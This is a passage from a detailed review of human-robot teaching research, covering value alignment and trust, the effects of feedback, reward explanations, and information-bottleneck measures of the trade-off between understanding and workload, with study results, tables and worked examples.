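- The non-adaptive learner inferred the person's weights from the recommendations they accepted and rejected. It used them to predict the person's trust and choices, but its advice still served its own weights.
- The adaptive learner inferred the person's weights in the same way and adopted them as its own.

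Participants moved the trust slider after every site and, after each mission, filled in questionnaires on trust, their intention to rely on the robot, and workload (the NASA-TLX without physical demand). Bhat and Shi scored team performance by the health and time left at the end, weighted by each person's previously stated preferences. Someone who gave health a weight of 0.7 and finished with 60% of their health and 20% of their time scored 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48.

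In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robots started with a good estimate of people's values. The estimate came from earlier participants in the same population, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 people, the robots started by treating every weighting of health against time as equally likely.

| | Good estimate: non-learner | Good estimate: non-adaptive | Good estimate: adaptive | No estimate: non-learner | No estimate: non-adaptive | No estimate: adaptive |
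|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Choices matching the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (7-point scale) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
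| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the robots started with a good estimate of people's values, adapting to each person brought no clear benefit. Only the intention to rely on the robot differed significantly, and it was lower for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner (p = .012). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it seem less predictable. This result doesn't mean that alignment is unimportant, because all three robots already had roughly the right values and the adaptive learner had little left to correct.

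Without a good estimate, the adaptive learner scored higher than both other robots on every measure of trust, on agreement and on intention to rely (p ≤ .004 for each comparison). The non-adaptive learner scored about the same as the non-learner. A robot apparently gains little trust by learning what people want if its advice doesn't change.

How much learning helps depends on how bad the alternative is. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, probably because its values were worse in the second, though the participants were also different people. In the researchers' simulations, a robot without an estimate of the person's values gives health and time equal weight. An injury there counts as much as a delay, but the delay is certain and the injury only possible, so the robot always rates going in unprotected as better. A person with a health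 weight of 0.7 would want protection whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 43%.

At the end of the second experiment, people trusted the adaptive learner slightly less than they had trusted any of the robots at the end of the first. Learning about each person over 40 decisions thus earned no more trust than a good guess about students at the same university. Bhat and Shi expect such guesses to be harder for a more varied population, where learning about each person would matter more.

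Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment. Bhat and Shi conclude that the adaptive learner raised trust while maintaining performance, but with 24 people, a rise from 45.9 to 51.6 could be a real benefit or chance. Participants rated their own performance higher and their frustration lower with the adaptive learner, and both ratings count towards the workload score. Ratings of mental demand and time pressure didn't differ significantly, so the lower workload may partly reflect satisfaction with the robot.

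### When a mismatch costs trust

Bhat and colleagues used simulated people to vary the danger of the mission and the values of both the person and the robot. Mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common, because the simulated people judged each piece of advice by how well it turned out according to their own values.

If a robot always recommends going in unprotected, a person whose health weight is 0.7 thinks the advice is good only when the site turns out to be empty. When 30% of sites hold threats, the robot is right 70% of the time by this person's standards, even though its values differ from theirs, but it is right only 30% of the time when 70% of sites hold threats. A person whose health weight is 0.3 thinks the advice is good whether or not the site holds a threat, because they mind the delay more than the injury. The adaptive learner therefore earned more trust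 than a robot with fixed, equal weights only from people who cared more about health than time.

Shared values can also fail to produce trust. Suppose the person and the robot both give health a weight of 0.9, and the chance of a threat is 20%. Using the armoured robot loses 1 point to delay, while going in without it loses 1.8 points on average, so the robot recommends protection. But four times out of five there is no threat, and the person sees an unnecessary delay. The robot loses trust even though its advice fits the person's values, because it plans for average outcomes while the person judges each outcome separately. Bhat and colleagues suggest that a robot working with very cautious people might do better to adopt their values only partly.

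These simulations show what the trust model predicts and are not independent evidence that alignment earns trust. The accompanying study with people isn't a replication, because it has the same 24 participants and results as the second experiment above. All of its missions were fairly dangerous, so the prediction about safer tasks remains untested.

### Higher trust and calibrated trust

A robot that gains trust by adopting people's values may have earned calibrated trust, or it may be telling people what they want to hear. Bhat and Shi can't distinguish the two with their measures, because they asked how much people trusted the robot and counted how often people's choices matched its advice, but did not report whether people followed good advice more often than bad.

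Two people may each agree with the robot at 36 of 40 sites, where one rejects the only four bad recommendations and the other accepts those but rejects four good ones. They have the same agreement count, even though the first person relies on the robot much more appropriately.

Agreement in this study may not even show that people relied on the robot. Bhat and colleagues think the drone usually gave people enough information to decide for themselves, and report that people made very similar choices with all three robots. If so, agreement was higher with the adaptive learner mostly because it had learned to recommend what people were going to do anyway.

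The results are still compatible with well-calibrated trust. The non-learner's advice suited participants badly in the second experiment, so they had good reason not to trust it much. A better test would keep the robot's values aligned and vary how much it knows about threats. People with calibrated trust should follow it less when its information is poor. If they trust it just as much because it shares their priorities, the alignment has made them overconfident in its competence. Higher trust isn't always better for the team, as Chen and colleagues showed with the robot that did better by losing trust it didn't deserve.

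The experiments also don't show whether trust keeps people teaching the robot. Participants taught it only by accepting or rejecting advice they had to respond to anyway, and nobody asked whether they would have kept giving feedback. If people who trust a robot accept its advice more automatically, as in the previous section's model, a robot that gains trust learns less from each acceptance.

### How giving feedback affects trust

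Giving a machine feedback may change how much people trust it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 people and a simulated face detector whose output the researchers had made by hand. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes drawn around the faces. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was correct, and believed their answers would go to the researchers.

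Every participant saw the system make 18 errors in the 90 photographs. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. The researchers expected people to gain trust if the system improved after their feedback and lose it otherwise. Instead, people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less (p < .01) and thought it less accurate (p < .01), whether or not it improved. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation between people. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remembered the errors better because they had worked on them. Participants may also have resented the extra work.

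The two groups differed in both the work they did and what they believed about its use. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated these factors in an experiment with 107 people, reusing some of the 2020 data. The system's accuracy was always 80%. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed than people who only judged the results (p < .05). Neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between these two groups, though the accuracy result was borderline (p = .050). The abstract nevertheless says that feedback lowered both, which these tests do not support. The original effect on trust therefore has not been clearly replicated, even with some of the same data.

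The same paper reports two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, in which a system classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the classifications, and some also changed the list of words that the system had marked as most relevant. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. All the groups came to think the system was more accurate, though its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the experiment with faces, all the groups came to think the system was less accurate, though its accuracy didn't change there either.

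Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who correct obvious mistakes dwell on the system's failings, while people who give their opinion feel they are shaping the system. They acknowledge that they didn't test this directly, and that the system also explained itself more in the text experiments. If they are right, telling a robot how close it may come should harm trust less than repeatedly catching a mug it is about to drop.

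In the closest comparable research with a robot, *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it as it learned how to behave properly in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Interactive teachers lost less trust at the start than supervisors did and had more trust in how the robot would do on additional tasks, even if it learned slowly.

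Chi and Malle's result may differ from the 2020 result because their robot improved strongly, although improvement did not protect trust in the face detector. The tasks and comparison groups also differed. Both results raise doubts about how well people calibrate their trust, because groups who saw comparable performance ended up with different levels of trust. Chi and Malle's interactive teachers also gave themselves more credit for the robot's progress than supervisors did. Some of that credit was probably undeserved, since the researchers controlled the robot's behaviour.

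### What teachers expect after a correction

A teacher who has just pushed a robot's arm away from a laptop will probably expect it to keep its distance next time. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) argue in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that people expect every lesson to have an effect and the learner to adapt during the lesson. They base this on theories of human learning and did not survey people who teach robots. Many robots, however, store what they are shown and update later.

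Dallas and colleagues distinguish four levels of "coupling" between teaching and learning. A robot carrying the mug might never learn from a push, learn once after the whole session, update after each trip across the table, or adjust continuously. They reviewed 20 papers and compared when each robot learned with when it seemed to the teacher to be learning.

Some robots appeared to learn when they didn't. In one study, a robot's gaze gave the impression that it was following and learning continuously, and teachers adapted their demonstrations to it even though its internal model never changed. Across several such studies, people exaggerated their movements or changed their timing for these robots.

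The opposite mismatch also wastes effort. In a study by Hou and colleagues that the review describes, some people gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything. They gave more redundant demonstrations, took longer and reported more mental workload than people whose robot learned and asked for help as they taught it. But the robot that learned along the way also chose when to ask, so seeing its progress may not have caused the improvement.

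Another study by Hou and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of what teachers see. The robot learned only after the session in both conditions, but in one it moved to a new position between demonstrations. People teaching the moving robot thought it more important to give varied examples, and their robot performed better afterwards. The movement may have influenced them by suggesting that the robot was learning, or by varying where each demonstration began.

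Teachers who see no sign of what the robot has learned may also stop too soon. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), simulated teachers significantly overestimated the robot's performance when it gave them no feedback, but in most cases could track its progress accurately when it did. These teachers knew how the robot updated its beliefs, which real people usually don't. A person who has worked hard on a lesson could easily make the same mistake.

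People who notice that nothing has changed may become frustrated. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which users were more frustrated when a system seemed to ignore their feedback than when they could not give any. They add that users may expect large changes sooner than a system can make them. A robot that learns cautiously from each correction could therefore disappoint its teacher even when it is learning correctly.

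Such disappointment could change the kind of feedback people give as well as reduce the amount. Chi and Malle (2023) report in a conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, that people choose between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it has done. Their choice depends on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and whether their trust in it is growing or shrinking. A robot whose improvement people can't see may therefore get a different kind of feedback from one whose progress is visible, and may wrongly infer that what the person wants has changed.

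*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) says that showing teachers what a robot has learned can help focus their teaching and may increase their trust. Dallas and colleagues warn that such signals should match what the robot is actually learning. In the studies they reviewed, a look from the robot led people to change how they taught, even though the robot had learned nothing.

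## Which reward explanations people understand, and at what workload

Unlike a look from the robot, a reward explanation can show the teacher what the robot has learned. Sanneman and Shah divide such explanations into those that describe the reward function's features and weights and those that show the resulting behaviour.

### Showing the weights or showing the behaviour

Suppose the coffee-mug robot has learned a weight of 5 for keeping the mug upright, 3 for distance from the person, 2 for staying low and 0.5 for distance from the laptop. Its teacher cares about the laptop as much as about the person, so the laptop weight should also be 3. Each family includes three ways to explain this reward function.

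| Family | Explanation | What the mug robot would show |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Full reward function | All four features with their weights |
| Features | Feature subset | Only the two largest weights: upright 5, person 3 |
| Features | Abstraction | One weight for "don't spill" and one for "keep clear of things" |
| Behaviour | Demonstration | Its best path across the table, and perhaps its worst |
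| Behaviour | Summary of important states | Short clips of the moments when a wrong move would cost it most |
| Behaviour | Decomposed reward | How much each feature adds to the score of each option |

Anyone who reads the full list can see the mistake. But Sanneman and Shah note that people may struggle to keep many features in mind at once, and that some features, such as those inside a neural network, mean nothing to them. Even someone who understands every weight may not be able to predict what the robot will do. For example, a teacher who reads "laptop 0.5" can tell that the weight is low, but not that the mug will pass a hand's width from the keyboard.

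Shorter explanations are easier to take in, but they can leave out the robot's mistake. If the robot picks the subset of features by weight, it omits the laptop because it undervalues it. Abstraction can also hide the mistake. Sanneman and Shah planned to define groups of features in advance and fit a weight to each group by regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the original scores. If the distances to the laptop and the person vary equally and independently, "keep clear of things" gets a weight of 1.75, halfway between 0.5 for the laptop and 3 for the person. The teacher may find that a little low, but can't tell that the robot is right about the person and wrong about the laptop. Grouping loses little information when the grouped features have similar weights.

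A demonstration shows the teacher directly how close the mug comes to the laptop, but different weights can produce the same path. In the earlier example, path A scored 4 for distance from the laptop and 3 for distance from the person, and path B scored 2 and 6. With the weights above, A is worth 11 and B is worth 19, so the robot takes B. If a lesson raises the laptop's weight from 0.5 to 4, A is worth 25 and B is worth 26, so the robot still takes B and the teacher sees no change, even though the robot has learned a great deal. Dallas and colleagues point out that teachers may not recognise that a robot has learned something until its behaviour changes noticeably.

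To choose which states a summary should include, Sanneman and Shah defined importance using Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward the robot expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. A state is important if the gap between its best and worst actions is large. Near the person's elbow, the best move might be worth 12 and the worst 2, a gap of 10. Near the laptop, the values might be 8 and 7. The summary would show the elbow and skip the laptop because the robot calculates importance from the same weights that the teacher needs to check.

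Decomposed rewards avoid this by splitting each option's score into parts. For path A, the laptop contributes 2 points and the person 9. For path B, the laptop contributes 1 and the person 18. The teacher can see that the laptop hardly affects the choice, but has to read several numbers for every option.

### Testing what people have understood

To compare explanations, researchers need to measure how well people understand the robot's reward. Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of this in 2021. People describe in their own words how the robot decides; pick the relevant features from a list that includes decoys, then weight them; choose between paths as the robot would; or demonstrate the path the robot would consider best.

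Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give formulas for two measures. For feature ranking, people put the features in order of importance. The score is the intersection over union of two sets of pairwise comparisons, one taken from the person's order and one from the robot's weights:

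feature ranking = |person's comparisons ∩ robot's comparisons| / |person's comparisons ∪ robot's comparisons|

The mug robot's four features make six pairs. Somebody who puts the laptop above staying low, but gets everything else right, agrees with the robot on five pairs. Together, the person's and the robot's sets contain seven different comparisons, because the disputed pair appears once in each direction, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. Somebody who gets half the pairs right scores 3/9, or 0.33. The score ignores the sizes of the weights, so a person who gets the order right but thinks the laptop's weight is 1.9 still scores 1.

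The second measure, best demonstration, uses regret, which is the reward lost by not taking the best path:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best path) − R(person's path)) / (R(best path) − R(worst path))

R is the robot's own reward. If the best path is worth 19, the worst 3, and the person demonstrates one worth 11, the score is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. The 2021 version of the formula divided by the best path's reward alone, which would give 0.58. If the robot also earned 100 points for arriving by any route, the 2021 version would score the same demonstration 0.93, although the person would have understood no more. The newer formula would still give 0.5.

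A demonstration tests a person's understanding of only the parts of the reward that affect the best path in the current layout. For example, if the laptop sits in a far corner, a person who is very wrong about its weight in the reward can still demonstrate the best path.

Both formulas can compare the robot's actual reward with either the reward the person wants it to have or the reward the person thinks it has. Sanneman and colleagues use them for the second comparison, so a teacher can get a perfect score for understanding even when the robot's reward is badly wrong. In the mug example, a teacher gets a perfect score by knowing that the robot's reward puts very little weight on the laptop.

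Sanneman's thesis reports an experiment that checked four such measures with people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together across people, then found two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. This resembles the division Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021, when they planned separate totals for tests about features and tests about behaviour. Researchers therefore shouldn't substitute one kind of test for the other, because some people can recite the weights but can't plan with them, while others can imitate the robot but can't say what its objective is.

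A test that asks people to rank features favours an explanation that lists them, since people only need to remember what they read. This makes comparisons between explanations harder to interpret.

Some newer tests have people rank or predict behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward function implies, so it doesn't require an agreed list of features. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the test as part of the teaching. People watch demonstrations of one part of the robot's objective, such as the penalty for crossing mud, and then predict the robot's path in a new place. Three groups see the same demonstrations, but one only predicts the path, another also explains its reasoning, and the third works with erroneous examples.

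### More features, more work

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah predicted that explanations based on features would work better for simple rewards and explanations based on behaviour for complex ones. They then compared a broad range of explanations in experiments with people, published as *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They varied complexity by changing the number of features in the reward function, and measured understanding and workload.

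When the reward had more features, people reported a higher workload and understood it less well, which is unsurprising because four features make six pairs to put in order and ten make 45. Showing people the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except this one. Explanations based on behaviour therefore did not have the advantage for complex rewards that Sanneman and Shah had predicted.

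However, researchers can only show people a list of weights if the features have names that people understand. The case for showing behaviour is strongest when features lack such names, and varying the number of features doesn't test that situation.

The explanation people understood best was one of those that showed all or nearly all of the reward information, which were associated with higher workload. Abstractions were the next best understood. With complex rewards, they were associated with lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

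In other research on explainable AI, according to Sanneman and colleagues, transparency reduced workload in some studies by giving people information they needed, but increased it or had little effect in others. The results may differ because an explanation's effect on workload depends on what people would otherwise have to work out.

Sanneman's thesis also varied how many tasks people performed at once and how many robots shared the work. In the 2021 plan, one example of a second task was watching another robot cross rocky terrain. Sanneman and Shah expected understanding to suffer, but didn't expect a change in which family of explanations worked better. A third spoken or written weight still adds to what a person has to remember, whatever else they are doing.

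Together, the thesis experiments suggest that giving people more direct and complete information also increases their workload. Abstractions looked like a promising compromise if they suited the domain, the context and the person. The researchers made the abstractions in the 2022 study by hand and only later generated them automatically.

In the experiments on team size, people rated scenarios with more robots more positively than those with fewer. The thesis suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones. For example, one arm that carries the mug and another that clears the plates might be easier to follow than a single arm that alternates between both jobs. However, the ratings were subjective, and people may have liked the larger teams without understanding them better.

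These experiments address whether people understand an explanation, and at what cost. They don't show whether people then teach the robot better.

### Scouts that explain their proposals

Luyao Yuan and colleagues tested the whole loop from feedback to explanation and back in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*. Their participants commanded three simulated robot scouts on a 20-by-20-tile map, most of it hidden. The scouts had to find a safe route from one corner to the other, and on the way they could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map or collect resources.

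The researchers gave each participant percentages for how much the four goals mattered, and the scouts had to infer them. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected each proposal. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the game:

- With proposals only, they saw each route on the map and a sentence describing it.
- With brief explanations, they also read what each route was good for, for example that it was among the top 1% for saving time.
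- With full explanations, they read about costs as well as benefits, and could follow how the scouts' estimate of their values was changing.

The scouts learned the same way in all three versions. They treated a route the user accepted as more likely to fit the user's values than one the user rejected. Like the pragmatic robot in the soup example, they also assumed that users chose their answers partly to teach them.

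The scouts proposed whatever they currently rated best, rather than choosing proposals by information gain, so each proposal also showed what they had learned. Yuan and colleagues argue that the most informative proposal is usually one the robots are very unsure about, so it can make them look unreliable and misrepresent their values.

The analysis covered 45 people in each group. It measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, a correlation of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

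| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate against the user's values (correlation) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

Scouts that explained themselves learned the user's values better than scouts that didn't (p < .001). Both had the same learning algorithm and received the same kind of yes-or-no feedback, so the feedback must have been better when scouts explained themselves. Full explanations had no significant advantage over brief ones.

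Every two proposals, the researchers also asked participants what they thought the scouts' current priorities were. Full explanations did help here, as people who received them judged the priorities more accurately in the second half of the game than people who received brief ones (p ≤ .031). People who saw only proposals, and so had only the scouts' behaviour to learn from, did not measurably improve between the start and end of the game (p = .776). This fits the weaker results for behaviour in the 2022 experiments.

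So the people with full explanations understood the scouts better but didn't teach them significantly better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no mental capacity left after following the map and three scouts, or that the feedback may have been too coarse to convey what they knew. Three yes-or-no answers allow only eight combinations a round. A user who realised that the scouts undervalued suspicious devices could reject a route but couldn't tell them why.

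A quarter of the way through the game, scouts that explained themselves had already learned more about their users than scouts that didn't, and their estimates had largely settled. Understanding of the scouts didn't differ significantly between groups of users until halfway through, when there was little left to correct. Better feedback therefore came before any measurable improvement in understanding. A sentence saying that a route saves time may have helped people mainly by making the route easier to judge, since they no longer had to work out its effects from a line on a map.

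Rounds also took longer with full explanations, averaging about 120 seconds compared with about 82 for brief ones, including the researchers' questions. This was despite the system shortening messages it had already given and adapting explanations to users' satisfaction ratings to save their attention. Playing time is only an indirect sign of effort, and the study did not measure workload. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the scouts anyway because the scouts always reached their destination.

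The participants were students who had passed a test on the rules. The final analysis left out 13 people with outlying results, which can make groups look more distinct than they are. The participants also taught values the researchers had given them. People still working out what they want might get more from a full explanation, because a list of costs could remind them of something they had forgotten.

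### Understanding the robot and teaching it better

Two 2026 experiments test teaching by checking the reward function that the robot learns afterwards. Both use the coffee mug task, and the robot names the feature it is unsure about. This is a kind of feature subset chosen by uncertainty instead of weight, so the robot would mention a neglected laptop. In the ASQ study, people then gave demonstrations, and most of the improvement may have come from how the robot reweighted the demonstrations.

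In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had 12 people answer comparisons instead. For each of two tasks, participants answered ten questions in each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot told participants which feature it was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it, and whether it started from everything it had inferred from faulty demonstrations or first discarded what they implied about the neglected feature. In simulation, discarding that information and ignoring distracting objects improved the learned reward by an average of 13% after five questions.

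With real people, both the explanation and the better starting point improved the learned reward (p < .001 for each), and each made the other more effective (p = .002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = .002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = .026). Unlike in the ASQ study, explanations reduced workload (p = .002). Workload with explanations averaged only 17.4 out of 100, so this experiment again provides little evidence about people close to their limits.

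This is better evidence for explanations that help people teach, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading the explanation. The explanation also changes how the robot interprets the answers, because the robot assumes that people ignore every feature it didn't name. It changes which questions the robot asks too, since comparing two paths that are alike on the named feature would then teach it nothing. People may have found the task easier because they knew what to look for, or because the paths differed more clearly. To separate these causes, researchers could show two groups the same questions and give only one group the explanation. They would also need to test whether people understand the reward, because participants rated how well they understood the questions' purpose but didn't have to say what the robot had learned.

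As in the ASQ study, the explanations always named the right feature and participants knew all four objectives. A teacher who disagrees with the robot about which features matter could respond differently.

Focusing on one feature can harm learning, though the harm may appear only later. In simulations with a single neglected feature, learning with explanations improved quickly and then declined. The robot learned a lot about the laptop from the answers but nothing about how to balance it against the coffee or the person, so the laptop's weight grew relative to the others. As in the ASQ simulations, the simulated users ignored everything that the robot didn't name. The user study had only ten questions per task, too few to show whether real people would eventually have the same problem.

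Some participants noticed the difficulty. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without help. Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not significantly favour explanations (p = .231), even though explanations had made the questions easier. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should widen the person's attention again as it resolves its uncertainty, but leave open when to do this and whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

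## Measuring the trade-off between understanding and workload

In the 2022 experiments on reward explanations, the researchers grouped the features by hand and had to test an explanation on people to find out how much work it took. In 2023, Sanneman and colleagues proposed using a method called the information bottleneck to calculate a good grouping and its likely workload in advance. The method, which Naftali Tishby and others introduced in 1999, compresses a description while keeping the information that helps predict a chosen quantity, in this case the robot's reward.

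### Counting the bits in an explanation

The method has three variables. X is the values of all the features of a situation. Y is the reward the robot gives that situation. Z is the abstraction, meaning the group the explanation puts the situation in. If the robot explains its reward by colouring the table in three shades, Z is the shade of the spot under the mug. The person sees only the shade and has to predict the reward from it.

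The complexity of the explanation, I(X;Z), is the mutual information between X and Z, which is the number of bits that the group reveals about the exact situation. When every situation belongs to exactly one group, this is

I(X;Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the share of situations in group z. A single group has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal groups 1 bit, and eight equal groups 3 bits.

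Distortion is the average squared error of somebody who predicts the reward as well as possible from the group alone:

distortion = average of (predicted reward − actual reward)²

The best prediction for a group is the average reward of its members. Suppose there are four equally likely states, worth +1, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.

| Grouping | Complexity | Best predictions | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
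| All four together | 0 bits | 0 | 0.82 |
| +1 with +0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | +0.9 and −0.9 | 0.01 |
| +1 with −1, and +0.8 with −0.8 | 1 bit | 0 and 0 | 0.82 |
| Each state alone | 2 bits | Exact | 0 |

The two groupings in the middle have the same complexity, but one removes nearly all the error and the other removes none. A second bit of detail adds little, since it reduces the error only from 0.01 to 0.

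### A gap in the standard formula

The information bottleneck usually looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits of information the group gives about the reward. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity and is unrelated to the rationality parameter, which uses the same letter. Sanneman and colleagues expect this formula to group situations with similar rewards together as β rises.

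In the four-state example, all the rewards differ, so both 1-bit groupings reveal 1 bit about the reward and get the same score. The formula treats +1, +0.8 and −1 as labels and does not account for which are close together. Sanneman and colleagues recognise that informativeness does not account for the size of errors, so they evaluate explanations by squared error instead.

A further problem arises whenever the features fully determine the reward, as *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows. In the example, every grouping reveals as much about the reward as about the state, so the formula reduces to (1 − β) times the number of bits. Full detail scores highest when β is below 1, and the single group scores highest when β is above 1. All groupings tie when β is exactly 1, so no value of β singles out the sensible pair of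 groups.

Kolchinsky and colleagues also found that useless explanations can count as optimal. For each state, a robot could toss a coin and report the exact reward on heads and nothing on tails. This conveys 1 bit on average, so it scores as highly under the formula as the sensible grouping, but its distortion is 0.41, compared with 0.01 for the grouping.

Sanneman and colleagues generated their abstractions with software described in *Embo* (2021), using a variant of the method that also has these problems, which their paper doesn't discuss. The experiments are still sound, because the researchers calculated each abstraction's complexity and distortion after generating it, so those measurements don't depend on how the software found it. A designer who wants to generate explanations automatically would do better to minimise squared error directly, within a limit on bits.

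### Grids and colours

The first experiment used a five-by-five grid with a reward for each square. In one version, the best square was worth +1 and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it. In the other, the rewards were random numbers between −1 and +1. The explanation was a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions and gave a single value for each.

More detailed maps normally have less distortion, so the researchers needed some that were detailed but unhelpful. They made these by grouping the squares by something other than reward, such as column. In the distance grid, for example, grouping the squares into five columns gives a complexity of 2.3 bits and a distortion of 0.11. Grouping them by whether they are within two steps of the best square gives a complexity of only 1 bit and a distortion of 0.07.

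In the second experiment, the reward for each of 122 colours depended on how much blue it contained. In one version the reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue, while in the other it jumped up and down, so two nearly identical blues could have very different rewards.

Each participant saw one explanation for each version. They ranked squares or colours by importance, which tested their understanding of the features. They then chose the best path through a grid, which tested whether they could act on the reward, and finally filled in the NASA-TLX. Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 completed the colour experiment. The analysis covered 45 in each, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers.

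The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders and run from −1 to 1.

| | Random grid | Distance grid | Smooth colour reward | Jumping colour reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature understanding | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and quality of the chosen path | −0.68 | −0.63 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

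In all four cases, people understood the features less well when distortion was higher. The test's design partly explains this, because the heat map stayed on the screen while people ranked the squares. If a map gives the best and worst squares the same value, somebody who reads it perfectly will rank them equal and lose marks. The correlation of −0.97 therefore shows that distortion predicts what people can read off a map in front of them. The test didn't measure what they would remember a minute later while holding a robot arm.

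People can score poorly even when the correlation is strong. The researchers fitted a line to the pooled results from both grids. At zero distortion, it predicts a nearly perfect path but a ranking score of only 0.35 out of 1, about what somebody would get by putting half the pairs in the right order. The paper doesn't comment on this. Ranking 25 squares by typing in numbers may be harder than tracing a path over a coloured map, or the scoring may penalise ties heavily.

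In the colour experiment, distortion did not significantly predict the quality of people's paths, even in the pooled analysis (p = .12). Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some people found the best path by luck, even with an uninformative explanation. People also had to look up each colour's value on one chart and then apply it to a separate grid, whereas in the first experiment the map covered the grid they were crossing. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons, but the second matters for designing explanations. A teacher would presumably find a heat map projected onto the table easier to use than the same map on a tablet.

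The researchers also suggest that smooth rewards are easier to explain through abstractions than jumping ones, because distortion and feature understanding were more closely related for the smooth ones. The difference is small for the colours (−0.47 versus −0.40).

### How well complexity predicts workload

The evidence on workload is weaker. Complexity and workload were significantly correlated in only one of four cases. Even there, complexity accounts for about 28% of the variation in people's workload ranks (a correlation of 0.53). In the other three cases, it accounts for between 3% and 6%.

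The p-values for the colours (.06 and .11) probably make the results look closer to significance than they are. With 45 people, these values match a one-sided test, which checks only whether workload rises with complexity. A two-sided test would give about .11 and .24, and the figures for the distance grid (p = .13) appear to come from a two-sided test.

However, a weak correlation across people is what one would expect if some people habitually give higher ratings than others. Each participant rated only two explanations, and a person who finds everything exhausting may give a simple map a higher score than somebody else gives a complicated one. Sanneman and colleagues therefore pooled the two versions of each experiment in a mixed model, which estimates a separate baseline for every person. In this analysis, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments (p < .001 for the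 grids, p < .05 for the colours):

grids: workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

colours: workload = 156.2 + 39.4 × complexity

If workload is the sum of six ratings from 0 to 100, as the size of the numbers suggests, each additional bit raised the average rating by 6 or 7 points. The slopes for the two tasks are similar, which is some evidence that the relationship is real. But at zero complexity, total workload was about 76 points higher in the colour task than in the grid task, roughly the increase from two extra bits of explanation. Different people did the two tasks, but the task itself probably mattered as much as the explanation did.

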